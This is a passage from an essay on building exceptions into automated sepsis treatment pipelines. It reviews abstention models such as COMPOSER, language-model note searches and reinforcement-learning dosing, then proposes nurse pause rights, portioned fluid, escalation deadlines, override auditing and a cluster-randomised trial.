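These methods were mostly built for questions whose answers someone can check later, such as whether a patient had sepsis, but nobody can check the right dose of fluid that way. Under a rule that defers only when the diagnosis is in doubt, the patients who most clearly have sepsis would get the fixed dose, even if their kidneys have failed.

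Some researchers have moved abstention to the treatment decision. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) does this for rules learned from past records. *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (2021) estimates a range for a treatment's effect on each person and withholds the recommendation if the range includes zero, which means the treatment might help or harm. The range widens if the data contain few similar people, nearly all of them received the same treatment, or a hidden factor could have influenced both the treatment and the outcome. When the researchers hid one such factor from a standard test dataset, withholding more recommendations reduced the error rate among the rest.

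This method comes closer to what the catheter case needs, because it allows for a missing fact that nobody has identified. But somebody has to decide in advance how much influence a hidden factor could have. If they assume very little, the dialysis patient gets the standard recommendation, and if they assume a lot, the software abstains for most patients. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023) combines this caution with learning to defer, on the grounds that people can act on factors missing from the data, though that helps only if the person who receives the case looks at the patient.

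Treatment also involves a series of decisions, and a model can defer to a doctor partway through. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021) compares deferring now with waiting one more step. The model defers if the probability that deferring now leads to a better outcome, minus a penalty for deferring, exceeds a safety threshold. When giving fluid, a model using such a rule could start the infusion and call a doctor before the second litre.

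### How COMPOSER sets unfamiliar patients aside

COMPOSER, the sepsis model that UC San Diego later linked to fewer deaths, has a built-in way to abstain. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical test of whether a new case resembles the cases a model learned from (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*).

The software condenses the patient's data into a short list of numbers and compares it with two reference sets from the training data, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. For each set, it calculates the share of examples that are at least as unusual as the new patient. If that share is 5 percent or less for both sets, COMPOSER labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no sepsis score. For example, if 30 of 1,000 septic examples and 40 of 1,000 non-septic ones were at least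 as unusual, the shares would be 3 and 4 percent, and the patient would get no score. If either share were 8 percent, the patient would get one.

Shashikumar and colleagues tested COMPOSER on data from emergency departments and intensive care units in two health systems. COMPOSER set aside roughly 20 percent of the hourly readings from patients without sepsis and 8 percent of those from septic patients. Typically, only about 1 percent of septic patients had every relevant reading set aside. In the second health system, COMPOSER raised 78 to 85 percent fewer false alarms than a simpler neural network, although it also differed from that network in other ways.

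The test can catch a data entry error or a patient unlike anyone in the training data, but it would probably miss the catheter. The 2021 version used 40 clinical variables, none of which recorded dialysis. One was creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. A high level is a clue, but sepsis can also injure healthy kidneys, so creatinine alone does not identify a dialysis patient. Emergency departments treat dialysis patients regularly, so the woman's data might well have resembled the training data. Passing the test would then mean only that COMPOSER had a reasonable basis for estimating her risk of sepsis.

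Setting a case aside does not defer it to staff unless someone has defined how they should respond. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low score. They suggest sorting these cases by cause, so that missing data could lead to a recommendation for more laboratory tests.

### Searching the notes

Nurses' and doctors' notes contain much that is missing from the fields most sepsis models use. In Singapore, Goh and colleagues built a model called SERA from 5,317 patients' records and 114,602 clinical notes. Nguyen and colleagues report that its AUROC reached 0.94 for predicting sepsis 12 hours ahead. Compared with doctors' own predictions, it increased early detection by up to 32 percent and reduced false positives by up to 17 percent.

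*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes how the UC San Diego group added a language model to COMPOSER. If COMPOSER's score is above 0.75, the system alerts the nurse whatever the notes contain. If the score is between 0.5 and 0.75, where false alarms are common, the language model searches the notes for about 50 signs, such as fever or low urine output. It checks for each sign three times and keeps the majority answer. A formula then uses these findings to rank severe sepsis against 18 conditions that can resemble it, including heart failure and a blood clot in the lungs. In this range, the system sends an alert only if sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

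On past records, positive predictive value rose from 22.6 to 52.9 percent, while the share of septic patients the system caught barely changed (72.9 against 72.1 percent). The researchers then ran the system live on 754 emergency visits without showing staff the alerts. Positive predictive value rose from 25.1 to 58.2 percent, and the system still caught 70.8 percent of septic patients.

These figures probably overstate the system's accuracy. The researchers counted an alert for a septic patient as correct if sepsis ranked anywhere in the top five, but counted a false alarm for a patient without sepsis only if sepsis ranked first, even though a lower rank could also trigger an alert. However, two doctors who reviewed 50 of the false alarms agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time of the alert, so some of those alerts could have been useful. Staff never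 saw the alerts, so the test could not show whether patients would have done better.

Neither SERA nor the San Diego system searched for reasons to withhold or reduce treatment in a patient who does have sepsis. The San Diego search terms include fluid in the lungs and raised BNP, a hormone that the heart releases under strain. These findings should make a doctor cautious about giving fluid, but the formula uses them only to rank sepsis against other diagnoses. Someone with both sepsis and a failing heart can still trigger an alert. The list of signs includes nothing about dialysis or chronic kidney failure.

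Adding dialysis would be easy, because the system inserts each sign into the same standard prompt. The catheter would then be a known exception, and the search would find it if any note mentioned it. But the search would not have helped if the hospital had no notes about the woman yet. In the retrospective test, the language model ran only once certain notes were available, and in live use it could also read unfinished ones. Hart's patient had just arrived, and the ambulance crew was still giving its report when the flag appeared.

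### Letting a model choose the dose

A model can choose a dose for every patient instead of looking for exceptions to a fixed dose. Many researchers have tried this with reinforcement learning, in which software learns which sequences of actions lead to the best results. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017) uses this method because ordinary machine learning needs examples of correct answers, and doctors do not agree on what good sepsis treatment is. Reinforcement learning needs only a measure of the outcome, such as whether the patient survived.

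The best-known of these models is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. According to *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they grouped patients' measurements into clusters, called states, and divided doses of fluid and vasopressors into levels. A method called Q-learning then estimated how good each dose a is in each state s:

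Q(s, a) = average of [r + γ × the best Q in the next state].

Here r is the reward, which depends on whether the patient eventually survives, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards a little less weight. In each state, the model recommends the dose with the highest Q. It learns entirely from past records, since it would be unethical to let it try out doses on patients.

Komorowski and colleagues found that deaths were lowest among patients whose doctors had given doses close to the model's recommendations. This result has the same weakness as the observational studies of fluid, because doctors chose the doses. Suppose doctors who notice a dialysis catheter give less fluid, and dialysis patients die more often however much they receive. In records that don't mention dialysis, small doses will then appear to cause deaths, and the model may recommend more fluid for everyone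 whose data look similar, whether or not they are on dialysis.

A model can also lose the order of events if it averages measurements over each time step. Researchers conventionally divide a patient's stay into four-hour steps, but a patient can receive the whole fixed fluid dose in one hour. A patient whose blood pressure is dangerously low at noon and normal from one o'clock, after two litres of fluid, will look in the averaged data like someone with nearly normal pressure who received two litres anyway.

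Sun and Tang (2026), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared the usual four-hour time steps with other lengths. One-hour and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable results when the researchers used the same fixed estimate of doctors' usual behaviour throughout. The pattern changed with other set-ups, so the study does not prove that shorter steps are always better. It does show that step length, which many researchers choose by convention, can change what the model recommends.

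*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* reports, from a simulated trial, that forcing irregular treatment times into a fixed schedule can produce models that work well only on that schedule. The usual tests on past records do not reveal the problem if those records have been fitted to the same schedule. A hospital could therefore see excellent results and start a trial of an unsafe model.

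The OVISS study was narrower, covering only when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for patients already receiving norepinephrine. Researchers derived a rule from the records of 3,608 patients in California and tested it on records from other hospitals. Starting vasopressin earlier, as the rule recommends, was associated with 19 percent lower odds of death in hospital than usual care, according to CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality*. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care doctor quoted in the article, cautioned that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes better decisions than clinicians. She took it as support for earlier vasopressin, which guidelines already favour. Doctors can check a simple rule like this against what they know, and researchers could test it in a randomised trial without giving a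 model control of treatment.

In their May 2026 review, Nguyen and colleagues describe most of the evidence on AI for individual fluid dosing as retrospective and call for prospective tests. The French surgical trial was prospective, but it did not test sepsis treatment, and anaesthetists rejected a fifth of the doses the software proposed. People may also ignore good recommendations. Liu and colleagues mention a 2009 study that gave randomly chosen employment caseworkers a tool recommending the programme with the best estimated effect for each jobseeker, and the caseworkers largely ignored it.

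### How far current models narrow the gap

The San Diego study used Mixtral 8x7B, a language model far weaker than current ones. When the researchers asked it directly whether a patient had sepsis, it identified only 34.4 percent of cases, and 35.1 percent of its positive answers were right. It did much better when it only had to find individual signs and a formula weighed them. A current model would probably do better at both tasks. It could also recognise a dialysis patient from a note that never mentions dialysis, such as "missed her Tuesday session, last weight 3 kg over target". This makes current models useful for some unforeseen exceptions, because nobody has to list every phrase or condition in advance.

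A model can ask for facts that nobody has written down, which better reading wouldn't reveal. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested whether three recent models can tell when to ask. For each of 50 synthetic patients, each model saw 25, 50, 75 and then 100 percent of the evidence, without being told how much was missing. Each time, the model could give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician.

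The models, versions of Qwen, Gemini and GPT, disagreed on what to do in 137 of the 200 situations. Qwen asked for more evidence in half of the cases where it already had all of it. Gemini gave a diagnosis in 92 percent of cases where it had only three-quarters of the evidence. Yang and Wu also compared giving Qwen the fact it asked for with giving it one picked at random. Qwen made a diagnosis 68 percent of the time after the fact it chose and 57 percent after a random one, but this difference could be due to chance. Its choice of question did not reliably lead to more correct diagnoses.

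The test did not use the strongest models available, and its synthetic cases may be a poor guide to real ones. It was also easier than the catheter case in one respect, because a model that asked for more information could pick from a list of facts about the patient. The models only had to decide whether they knew enough to name the disease, whereas a sepsis system would have to think of dialysis without such a list and ask about it even when the diagnosis was already clear.

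For the woman in Hart's account, one question to the nurse before the infusion would have been enough. A current model could easily produce that question if instructed to check whether the fluid was safe. It might also recognise the catheter in a photograph, if someone took one. In both cases, a person or device at the bedside has to supply the information, and the infusion has to be delayed until the answer arrives or started slowly enough that the answer can still prevent harm.

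## How should exceptions be built into an automated pipeline?

Starting an infusion slowly gives staff time to notice that a patient is an exception. But noticing helps only if they are allowed to stop the infusion, someone comes to help when they do, and the next person to treat the patient is told about it. A hospital has to settle these things before the flag appears, because staff have no time to negotiate them while treating a patient in shock.

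No published study has tested a complete design of this kind. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of safeguards for machine-learning systems in daily use. Many of the studies proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic conditions. The safeguards rarely linked warnings from a running system to the people responsible for it. The best available design therefore combines parts that hospitals, factories and airlines already use with some reasonable guesses. The volumes and times given here are examples, and a hospital's clinicians would have to set the actual values.

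### Separate the safe steps from the risky ones

The steps in the bundle differ in how much they would harm a patient who did not need them and in how easily staff can undo them. One flag can start the safe steps immediately and hold the others for a check.

| Step | Harm if the patient did not need it | What the flag does |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs, blood tests, intravenous line | A needle stick and some staff time | Starts it at once |
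| Antibiotics | Side effects and resistant bacteria, though a doctor can cancel later doses | Calls a doctor to decide |
| First portion of fluid | Usually small | Starts it if blood pressure is low or lactate is high, after a quick check |
| Rest of the fluid | Fluid in the lungs, which is hard to remove if the kidneys have failed | Releases one portion at a time |
| Vasopressors | Reduced blood flow to some tissues | Nothing, since a doctor has to order them |

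Antibiotics can wait briefly for a doctor, since the Surviving Sepsis Campaign recommends giving them ideally within an hour even to the most urgent patients.

Boston Medical Center and UCLA already divide their protocols in roughly this way, but nobody has compared a divided bundle with an undivided one. The main drawback is unnecessary testing. At the accuracy of the newer Epic model, three-quarters to seven-eighths of the patients who have blood drawn will not have sepsis.

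*LERA* (Liu, 2026) proposes a stricter arrangement called "default-block", in which the system cannot carry out any action until somebody has judged that it should. No trial has tested this proposal. Default-block would delay a blood test without preventing much harm, but it makes more sense for the second litre of fluid.

### Check for known exceptions before the fluid

Before the first portion, software should search the record for dialysis, heart failure and fluid in the lungs. Because the record may be empty, it should also display one question for the nurse covering the same conditions, and treat "not sure" as yes.

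If the answer is yes, the pipeline should give a smaller first portion of fluid and have a doctor come to the bedside before the second. It should not cancel the fluid, because too little can also be fatal.

The closest evidence is the small trial in which clinicians sorted patients by ultrasound before choosing the volume. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review from July 2026, found that related ideas, such as ranking alerts by severity, had proved feasible only in single-site studies. The check takes less than a minute, but the larger burden is on the doctor's time, since between a fifth and a third of septic emergency patients may have a condition on the list.

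### Let the nurse pause one step

No list of exceptions will cover everything, so the person at the bedside needs a way to act on an unforeseen one. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites an argument that people can oversee a system effectively only if they have the power to change what happens, access to the relevant facts, self-control and suitable intentions. Hart had the facts, but his only power was to refuse an instruction from his charge nurse.

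A pause button for each step would let nurses interrupt that step but not cancel the treatment. If a nurse pauses the fluid, the blood tests and antibiotics continue, so a mistaken pause delays only the fluid by a few minutes.

Hospital staff already improvise something similar. In an interview for *Ethical, Medicolegal, and Organisational Pressures Shape Patient Safety at Hospital Interfaces*, a Romanian intensive care nurse said that when a label does not match a chart, "I stop and ask for confirmation". Staff accepted the delay in order to be certain. No trial has measured whether a formal right to pause a sepsis treatment helps patients, and nurses will sometimes pause fluid that a patient needed.

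### Decide who answers, and what happens if nobody does

A pause is dangerous if nobody responds to it, as the delays in Strom's trial of a near-total drug block showed. Each pause therefore needs a named person to respond, a deadline, and a rule for what happens if that person doesn't respond in time.

Swedish hospitals have such a person for strokes among patients already on their wards. *Exploring strategies for management of in-hospital stroke in Sweden*, based on interviews with six physicians, describes a "key player" with stroke expertise who decides by phone or at the bedside whether to go ahead with an urgent scan or call off the alert. The physicians said ward staff sometimes hesitate to call because they are unsure of the symptoms. A sepsis pause would have the same problem if nurses felt they needed to be right before using it.

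An exception needs a response as fast as the danger requires. Virginia Mason, a hospital in Seattle, lets any employee report a threat to a patient's safety. *Alert system helps stop error before it harms* describes a hotline with a specialist available 24 hours a day, and the hospital aims to resolve the most serious reports within 24 hours. A day is quick for correcting a hazardous procedure but too slow to help a patient whose infusion has been paused.

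For a decision about fluid, a doctor might have five minutes to answer and a second doctor another five, after which the call would go to the rapid response team. If nobody has come by then, and the patient's blood pressure is low but breathing is no worse, the nurse would give one more small amount of fluid. If breathing is worse, the nurse would keep the fluid off. This requires a backup doctor who is free to come, which a small hospital may not have at night.

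### Give the fluid in portions

Giving the fluid in portions lets staff reconsider between them. The Campaign suggests guiding fluid with tests of how the circulation responds, such as the leg raise, rather than with physical examination alone, though it rates the evidence for those tests as low-certainty.

Reassessment can also be falsely reassuring. Early improvement did not mean safety in the FEAST trial, so a patient who looks better after 250 millilitres could still be harmed by the next litre.

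For a 70-kilogram adult, the fixed dose of 2,100 millilitres can be given in nine portions of up to 250 millilitres or five of up to 500. If a nurse spends two minutes on each check between portions, the checks take 16 minutes in total with the smaller portions and 8 with the larger.

### How pilots and factory workers interrupt a procedure

Aviation and car manufacturing let people interrupt a standard procedure and explain afterwards. Nobody has compared either system with an alternative in a randomised trial, but decades of use have exposed their practical problems.

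eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, a section of the US general flight rules, allows a pilot in an emergency that requires immediate action to "deviate from any rule of this part to the extent required". The pilot must file a written report only if the regulator asks for one. Airline pilots have similar freedom but must always report, within 10 days after returning to their home base, according to eCFR's *Flight Operations*.

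When a system departs from its protocol, it should warn others immediately, even if the explanation comes later. eCFR's *Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions* requires a pilot who departs from an air traffic control clearance in an emergency to notify controllers as soon as possible, since other aircraft may be relying on the original plan. Under the airline rules, a dispatcher on the ground shares responsibility for the flight. A dispatcher who learns of an emergency and cannot reach the pilot must declare an emergency and take whatever action seems necessary.

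Bedside nurses lack the final authority that a pilot has over an aircraft, so they should have a narrower power to pause a step without choosing a different treatment. They can still act first and report later, because a nurse who must finish a form before stopping an infusion will stop fewer infusions.

Even a mild follow-up can discourage people from reporting problems. General Aviation News (2026) reports that a pilot had an electrical fault on take-off, asked to return to the field without declaring an emergency, and got a call from the regulator the next day. After reading about it online, other pilots said they would stop reporting mechanical problems to controllers and would land at a field without a tower instead. They may just have been venting, but a hospital that questions nurses about every pause could get the same reaction.

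When Toyota's assembly workers notice a problem, they pull a cord that sounds an alarm and turns on a yellow light. Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory* (2026) explains that the line keeps moving to the end of the current work cycle, perhaps 5 to 30 seconds away, and stops there only if the worker and a team leader haven't solved the problem by then. Usually only one segment stops, because small stocks of unfinished cars keep the next segment busy for up to about 10 minutes. According to Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), Toyota delays the stop to give the supervisor time to help and to keep the work stations in step.

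The end of a portion of fluid can serve as the fixed point. If the nurse calls a doctor when the first portion starts, the doctor has about ten minutes to arrive before anyone has to decide about the second. The Lean Enterprise Institute notes that a machine's sensor can also set off the signal in a factory. Similarly, a sepsis model could defer to a doctor when its data are missing or contradictory. The comparison with a factory fails if a patient's breathing suddenly gets worse, because the nurse then has to stop the fluid at once. It also fails if nobody comes, because a patient in shock can't wait safely the way a half-built car can.

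Toyota stabilized its production process and hired enough team leaders before it relied on the andon cord. The handbook that Lean Blog draws on warns against installing cords without that support. Mark Graban, who writes the blog, has seen hospitals send their equivalent alerts to an email inbox or a phone line that sometimes goes to voicemail.

### Keep a short record and use it

The exception record should state what changed, why, and who decided. "Fluid held at 250 mL, dialysis catheter, R. Osei" is enough. Doctors should also give a brief reason when they order the full dose for a patient with a known exception, so that neither choice takes less paperwork.

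Every later step has to receive the change. A message alone may not be enough, as the cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County showed. A safer design would keep one current status for each treatment, and the infusion pump, the nurse's task list and the receiving ward would all check it before anyone gives more. Connecting those systems may be the most expensive part of the design.

Reviewers can then read a sample. For *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight's team picked the 62 prescribers who overrode drug alerts most often and drew eight overrides at random from each. This is a good way to find careless overrides, but it misses people who never override anything, so a hospital should also sample patients with a known exception who received the full dose without a pause. Persell's reviewers needed at most five minutes a case. At that rate, 24 cases a month would take up to two hours.

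The committee should use the sample to revise the protocol. Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota’s First Andon Cord?* (2026) reports that Toyota expected team leaders to spend quiet periods investigating earlier calls so that the same problem would not recur. If several nurses pause fluid for the same good reason, the committee can add that reason to the list of known exceptions. It should also remove exceptions that trials show to be mistaken.

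### Very low and very high override rates

An override rate near zero can mean that the protocol is excellent or that staff have given up objecting. In 2007, workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, while workers at a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled theirs twice a week. Ford almost certainly did not have a thousand times fewer problems. According to Lean Blog, the BBC blamed Ford's low number on a long history of mistrust between workers and managers.

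The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, found something similar in recruitment. Employers told it that managers reviewed the scores software gave to job applicants, but the ICO's *meaningful human involvement* reports frequent evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates.

Reviewing a sample of charts can show whether staff override the protocol too rarely. In an invented example, reviewers judge the full dose wrong for 5 percent of septic patients, and staff override it for 0.5 percent. Even if every override was right, staff caught only a tenth of the exceptions. If staff had overridden the dose for 40 percent of patients, the overrides for at least 35 percent of patients would be mistakes, unless the reviewers had missed some exceptions.

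Hospitals should count exceptions made because "this patient does not have sepsis" separately from those made because "this patient has sepsis but should not get this fluid dose". Most flags are wrong, so a combined rate would mainly measure the model's false alarms and could hide that nobody questions the dose.

High override rates often point to a faulty alert. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, examined about 1,500 alerts that interrupted staff at the Mayo Clinic. Eleven accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Nurses overrode one alert, about suicide risk, 98 percent of the time. It appeared for patients with a diagnosis such as depression on their problem list, even when they had come in for something else. Overrides of another alert, about isolating infectious patients, rose sharply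 in April 2023. Its programming had not changed, but the clinic had just stopped requiring everyone to wear masks.

Reviewers can tell little from the override rate alone about whether the overrides were appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* cites a study in which potential or actual drug harm followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. Two hospitals with the same override rate could therefore have very different amounts of harm. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) for this reason recommends combining override rates with reviews of individual cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) suggests that senior clinicians look for clusters of overrides every week or month, and after any incident or software update.

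A hospital can also test whether its staff feel free to object. The ICO's *Human review* suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation feeds reviewers deliberately misleading information to see whether their review is meaningful. A hospital should do this in a simulation, using a mannequin with a dialysis catheter, not while staff are treating real patients.

### Stop scoring good exceptions as failures

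Nurses will soon stop using a pause if it lowers the hospital's score. Virginia Mason's dashboard showed a red light when a patient lacked a recommended treatment. According to Virginia Mason Institute's *Implementing a Real-Time Visual Monitoring System to Improve Quality and Safety*, staff could turn the light off immediately if the treatment was wrong for that patient, so they knew any light still on was a real omission.

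A hospital's internal sepsis report should count full doses, justified exceptions and omissions separately. If 82 of 100 patients got the full dose, 11 were justified exceptions and 7 were missed, a single score of 82 percent would count the justified exceptions as failures. Excluding them would raise the score to 92 percent (82 of 89), but staff could then improve it further by relabelling omissions as exceptions. Reviewing a sample of the exceptions would limit this but add work.

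Medicare's rules already accept most smaller doses of fluid with a documented reason. CMS could also accept a reason for giving no fluid, provided a doctor has examined the patient. Until it does, a hospital has to be willing to let an occasional case fail the rules.

### A dialysis patient, minute by minute

The whole design fits into a short program. In this version, "risk" means that the record shows, or the nurse reports, a known exception.

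```
WHEN the flag appears:
    START tests, intravenous line and blood cultures
    CALL doctor to decide on antibiotics
    risk = record or nurse reports dialysis, heart failure
           or trouble breathing   ("not sure" counts as yes)

    IF blood pressure is low OR lactate is 4 or more:
        target  = 30 mL per kg, unless a doctor changes it
        portion = 250 mL if risk, otherwise 500 mL
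        IF risk: CALL doctor to the bedside
        REPEAT until the target is reached:
            give one portion
            check blood pressure, breathing and oxygen
            IF risk OR breathing is worse: PAUSE fluid

CALL doctor:
    no answer in 5 minutes      -> call the backup doctor
    no answer in 5 more minutes -> call the rapid response team

PAUSE a step (the nurse can do this at any moment):
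    stop that step only, and CALL doctor unless one is present
    IF a doctor answers: follow the doctor's order
    IF nobody has come 10 minutes after the call:
        IF the step is fluid, pressure is low, breathing no worse:
            give one 250 mL portion and check again
        OTHERWISE keep the step paused
    RECORD what changed, why and who decided
    SEND the record to every later step
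```

A hypothetical patient weighs 70 kilograms, has low blood pressure and receives dialysis at another clinic, so the hospital has no record of her kidney failure. The hardwired pipeline gives her 2,100 millilitres of fluid over an hour.

| Minute | Exception-ready pipeline | Hardwired pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Flag appears. Software orders tests and calls a doctor. The record search finds nothing | Flag appears and starts the whole bundle |
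| 1 | Nurse sees the catheter and reports dialysis. Software calls the doctor to the bedside | Nurse sees the catheter and looks for a doctor |
| 5 | Nurse draws blood and starts the first 250 mL | Nurse draws blood and starts 2,100 mL |
| 6 | First doctor has not answered, so software calls the backup | 35 mL given |
| 10 | Backup doctor arrives, examines her and orders antibiotics | 175 mL given |
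| 15 | 250 mL given. Pressure is still low and oxygen is steady. Doctor orders another 250 mL and norepinephrine | 350 mL given |
| 20 | Antibiotics start | 525 mL given |
| 25 | 500 mL given. Oxygen has fallen from 96 to 91 percent, so the nurse pauses the fluid | 700 mL given |
| 27 | Doctor sets the total at 500 mL and enters the reason. The pump and task list update | 770 mL given |
| 65 | 500 mL given | 2,100 mL given, unless somebody has stopped it |

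The Campaign recommends the vasopressor norepinephrine ahead of dopamine, which the doctor chose in Hart's account, and suggests starting norepinephrine through an ordinary vein if a central line would cause a delay. The patient can therefore get blood pressure support soon after the doctor decides that more fluid is risky.

The two patients receive fairly similar amounts of fluid for the first 25 minutes. Almost all of the difference comes later, so a hardwired pipeline would do little extra harm if a doctor reliably arrived within half an hour and stopped the infusion. The new design makes the doctor's arrival part of the procedure. The new design could also be wrong for this patient, because her oxygen might have fallen due to pneumonia and she might have done better with another litre.

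Under the 2025 rules for SEP-1, the fluid step should pass, because the doctor ordered a definite amount and wrote the reason beside it.

### The delay for an ordinary patient

Most septic patients are not exceptions, and the design also has to let staff treat them quickly. Suppose a man of the same weight has pneumonia, low blood pressure, healthy kidneys and a strong heart. The nurse answers no to the question, which adds at most a minute, so his first fluid starts by minute 6 instead of at minute 5.

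He gets portions of 500 millilitres, each lasting about 14 minutes. The program continues unless something is wrong, so the nurse checks him after each of the first four portions while the next one runs. He has the full dose by minute 66, compared with minute 65 in the hardwired pipeline. If the nurse stopped the pump for a minute at every check, he would have it by minute 70.

The new protocol could delay antibiotics. If the hardwired protocol starts them at minute 15, waiting for a backup doctor might delay them until minute 20. If neither doctor answers and the rapid response team arrives at minute 15, the patient might get them at minute 25. All of these times are within the Campaign's one-hour limit, but they depend on the team coming.

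### Three objections

One worry is that exceptions will become so common that the rule rarely applies. When Virginia Mason planned its alerts, the fear was that "we would never get the line started again" (Virginia Mason Institute, *Safety Crusade*). The hospital went ahead and had executives answer the calls to show that it was serious. By the end of 2014 staff were making an average of 879 reports a month, and the hospital's goal was 1,000 (Virginia Mason Institute, *Patient Safety Survey Participation Sharply Increases*). Those reports rarely concerned a treatment with a five-minute deadline, so they are only weak reassurance.

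An exception in this design slows treatment but does not cancel it. If a third of patients turn out to be exceptions, they still get their first fluid, but in smaller portions and with a doctor present, which would be expensive.

Reviewers could also become a bottleneck. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated requests for approval wear people down until they approve by reflex. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians and found that each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30 percent drop in the likelihood of accepting one. The number of patients they saw made no clear difference. This suggests that repeated requests should concern a hospital more than its doctors' workload.

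At UC San Diego's two emergency departments, COMPOSER produced about 235 alerts a month, or eight a day. If half of those patients qualified for fluid and a third of that half had a known exception, doctors would get between one and two extra bedside calls a day across both departments. They would also make eight decisions a day about antibiotics, most of which they already make. A hospital whose model produces ten times as many alerts would have to raise its alert threshold before using this design.

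Handing the reviews to another AI system would not necessarily help. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested language models as overseers. When the models could see a detailed trace of how the work was done, they missed none of the flawed items, compared with 1.4 percent without a trace. But they also wrongly rejected 60 percent of the correct items, up from 39 percent. In a batch of 1,000 items, half of them flawed, the models would catch 7 more errors with the trace but send 105 more correct items back to people.

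The most serious objection is that delaying treatment kills patients. This is a strong argument against making every patient wait for a doctor before any treatment, but the design doesn't require that. It adds about a minute before an ordinary patient's first fluid, whereas the New York study that linked delay to deaths measured delay in hours. Nobody knows the effect of a one- or five-minute delay, but it is probably small for most patients.

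The objection holds where nobody can answer a call. On an understaffed ward at night, a patient in shock with a known exception might wait ten minutes between small portions of fluid. Such a hospital would do better to keep a standing order for fluid, given in portions, and let nurses stop it if the patient's breathing gets worse.

### A trial of the two pipelines

A trial should randomly assign whole emergency departments to one of the two pipelines, with the same model and threshold in both. Assigning individual patients would not work, because a nurse who has learned to pause fluid for one patient will do so for the next. Departments should not switch between pipelines for the same reason. Staff in the hardwired group would keep their right to refuse an unsafe order, so the trial would compare defaults without forcing anyone to give a dangerous treatment.

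The researchers should follow every flagged patient, including those who turn out not to have sepsis. The main outcome should be death from any cause within 90 days among patients who had low blood pressure or high lactate when the protocol began. They should also measure:

- new use of a ventilator, and fluid in the lungs, judged from scans by doctors who do not know which pipeline the patient had;
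- minutes to the first fluid, the first antibiotic and the answer to each pause;
- the volume of fluid given, and the reasons for every exception;
- staff time, including time taken from other patients.

A trial would have to be very large to detect a difference in deaths. If 15 percent of patients died with the hardwired pipeline, researchers would need about 4,700 patients in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 13 percent. Patients in the same department tend to resemble each other, and adjusting for this could easily double that number. A difference in how many patients develop fluid in the lungs would be much easier to detect. If it were as large as in ARISE FLUIDS, 5.0 percent against 0.6 percent, about 220 patients per group would be enough before the same adjustment.

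A trial that stopped after a few hundred patients could therefore show less fluid in the lungs but miss an increase in deaths from undertreatment. The researchers should decide in advance how large an increase they need to rule out. With 4,700 patients in each group, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points either way, and larger after allowing for differences between departments.

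Even a trial of that size might include only a few hundred dialysis patients, and it would test the whole package without showing which part mattered. Both problems can be partly solved. Some departments could use the portions without the pause, which would separate those two effects. And when a doctor is unsure whether a dialysis patient should have more fluid, the software could choose at random between continuing fluid and starting a vasopressor, with consent rules suited to emergencies. After enough such cases, the committee would have direct evidence about whether dialysis belongs on its list of exceptions.
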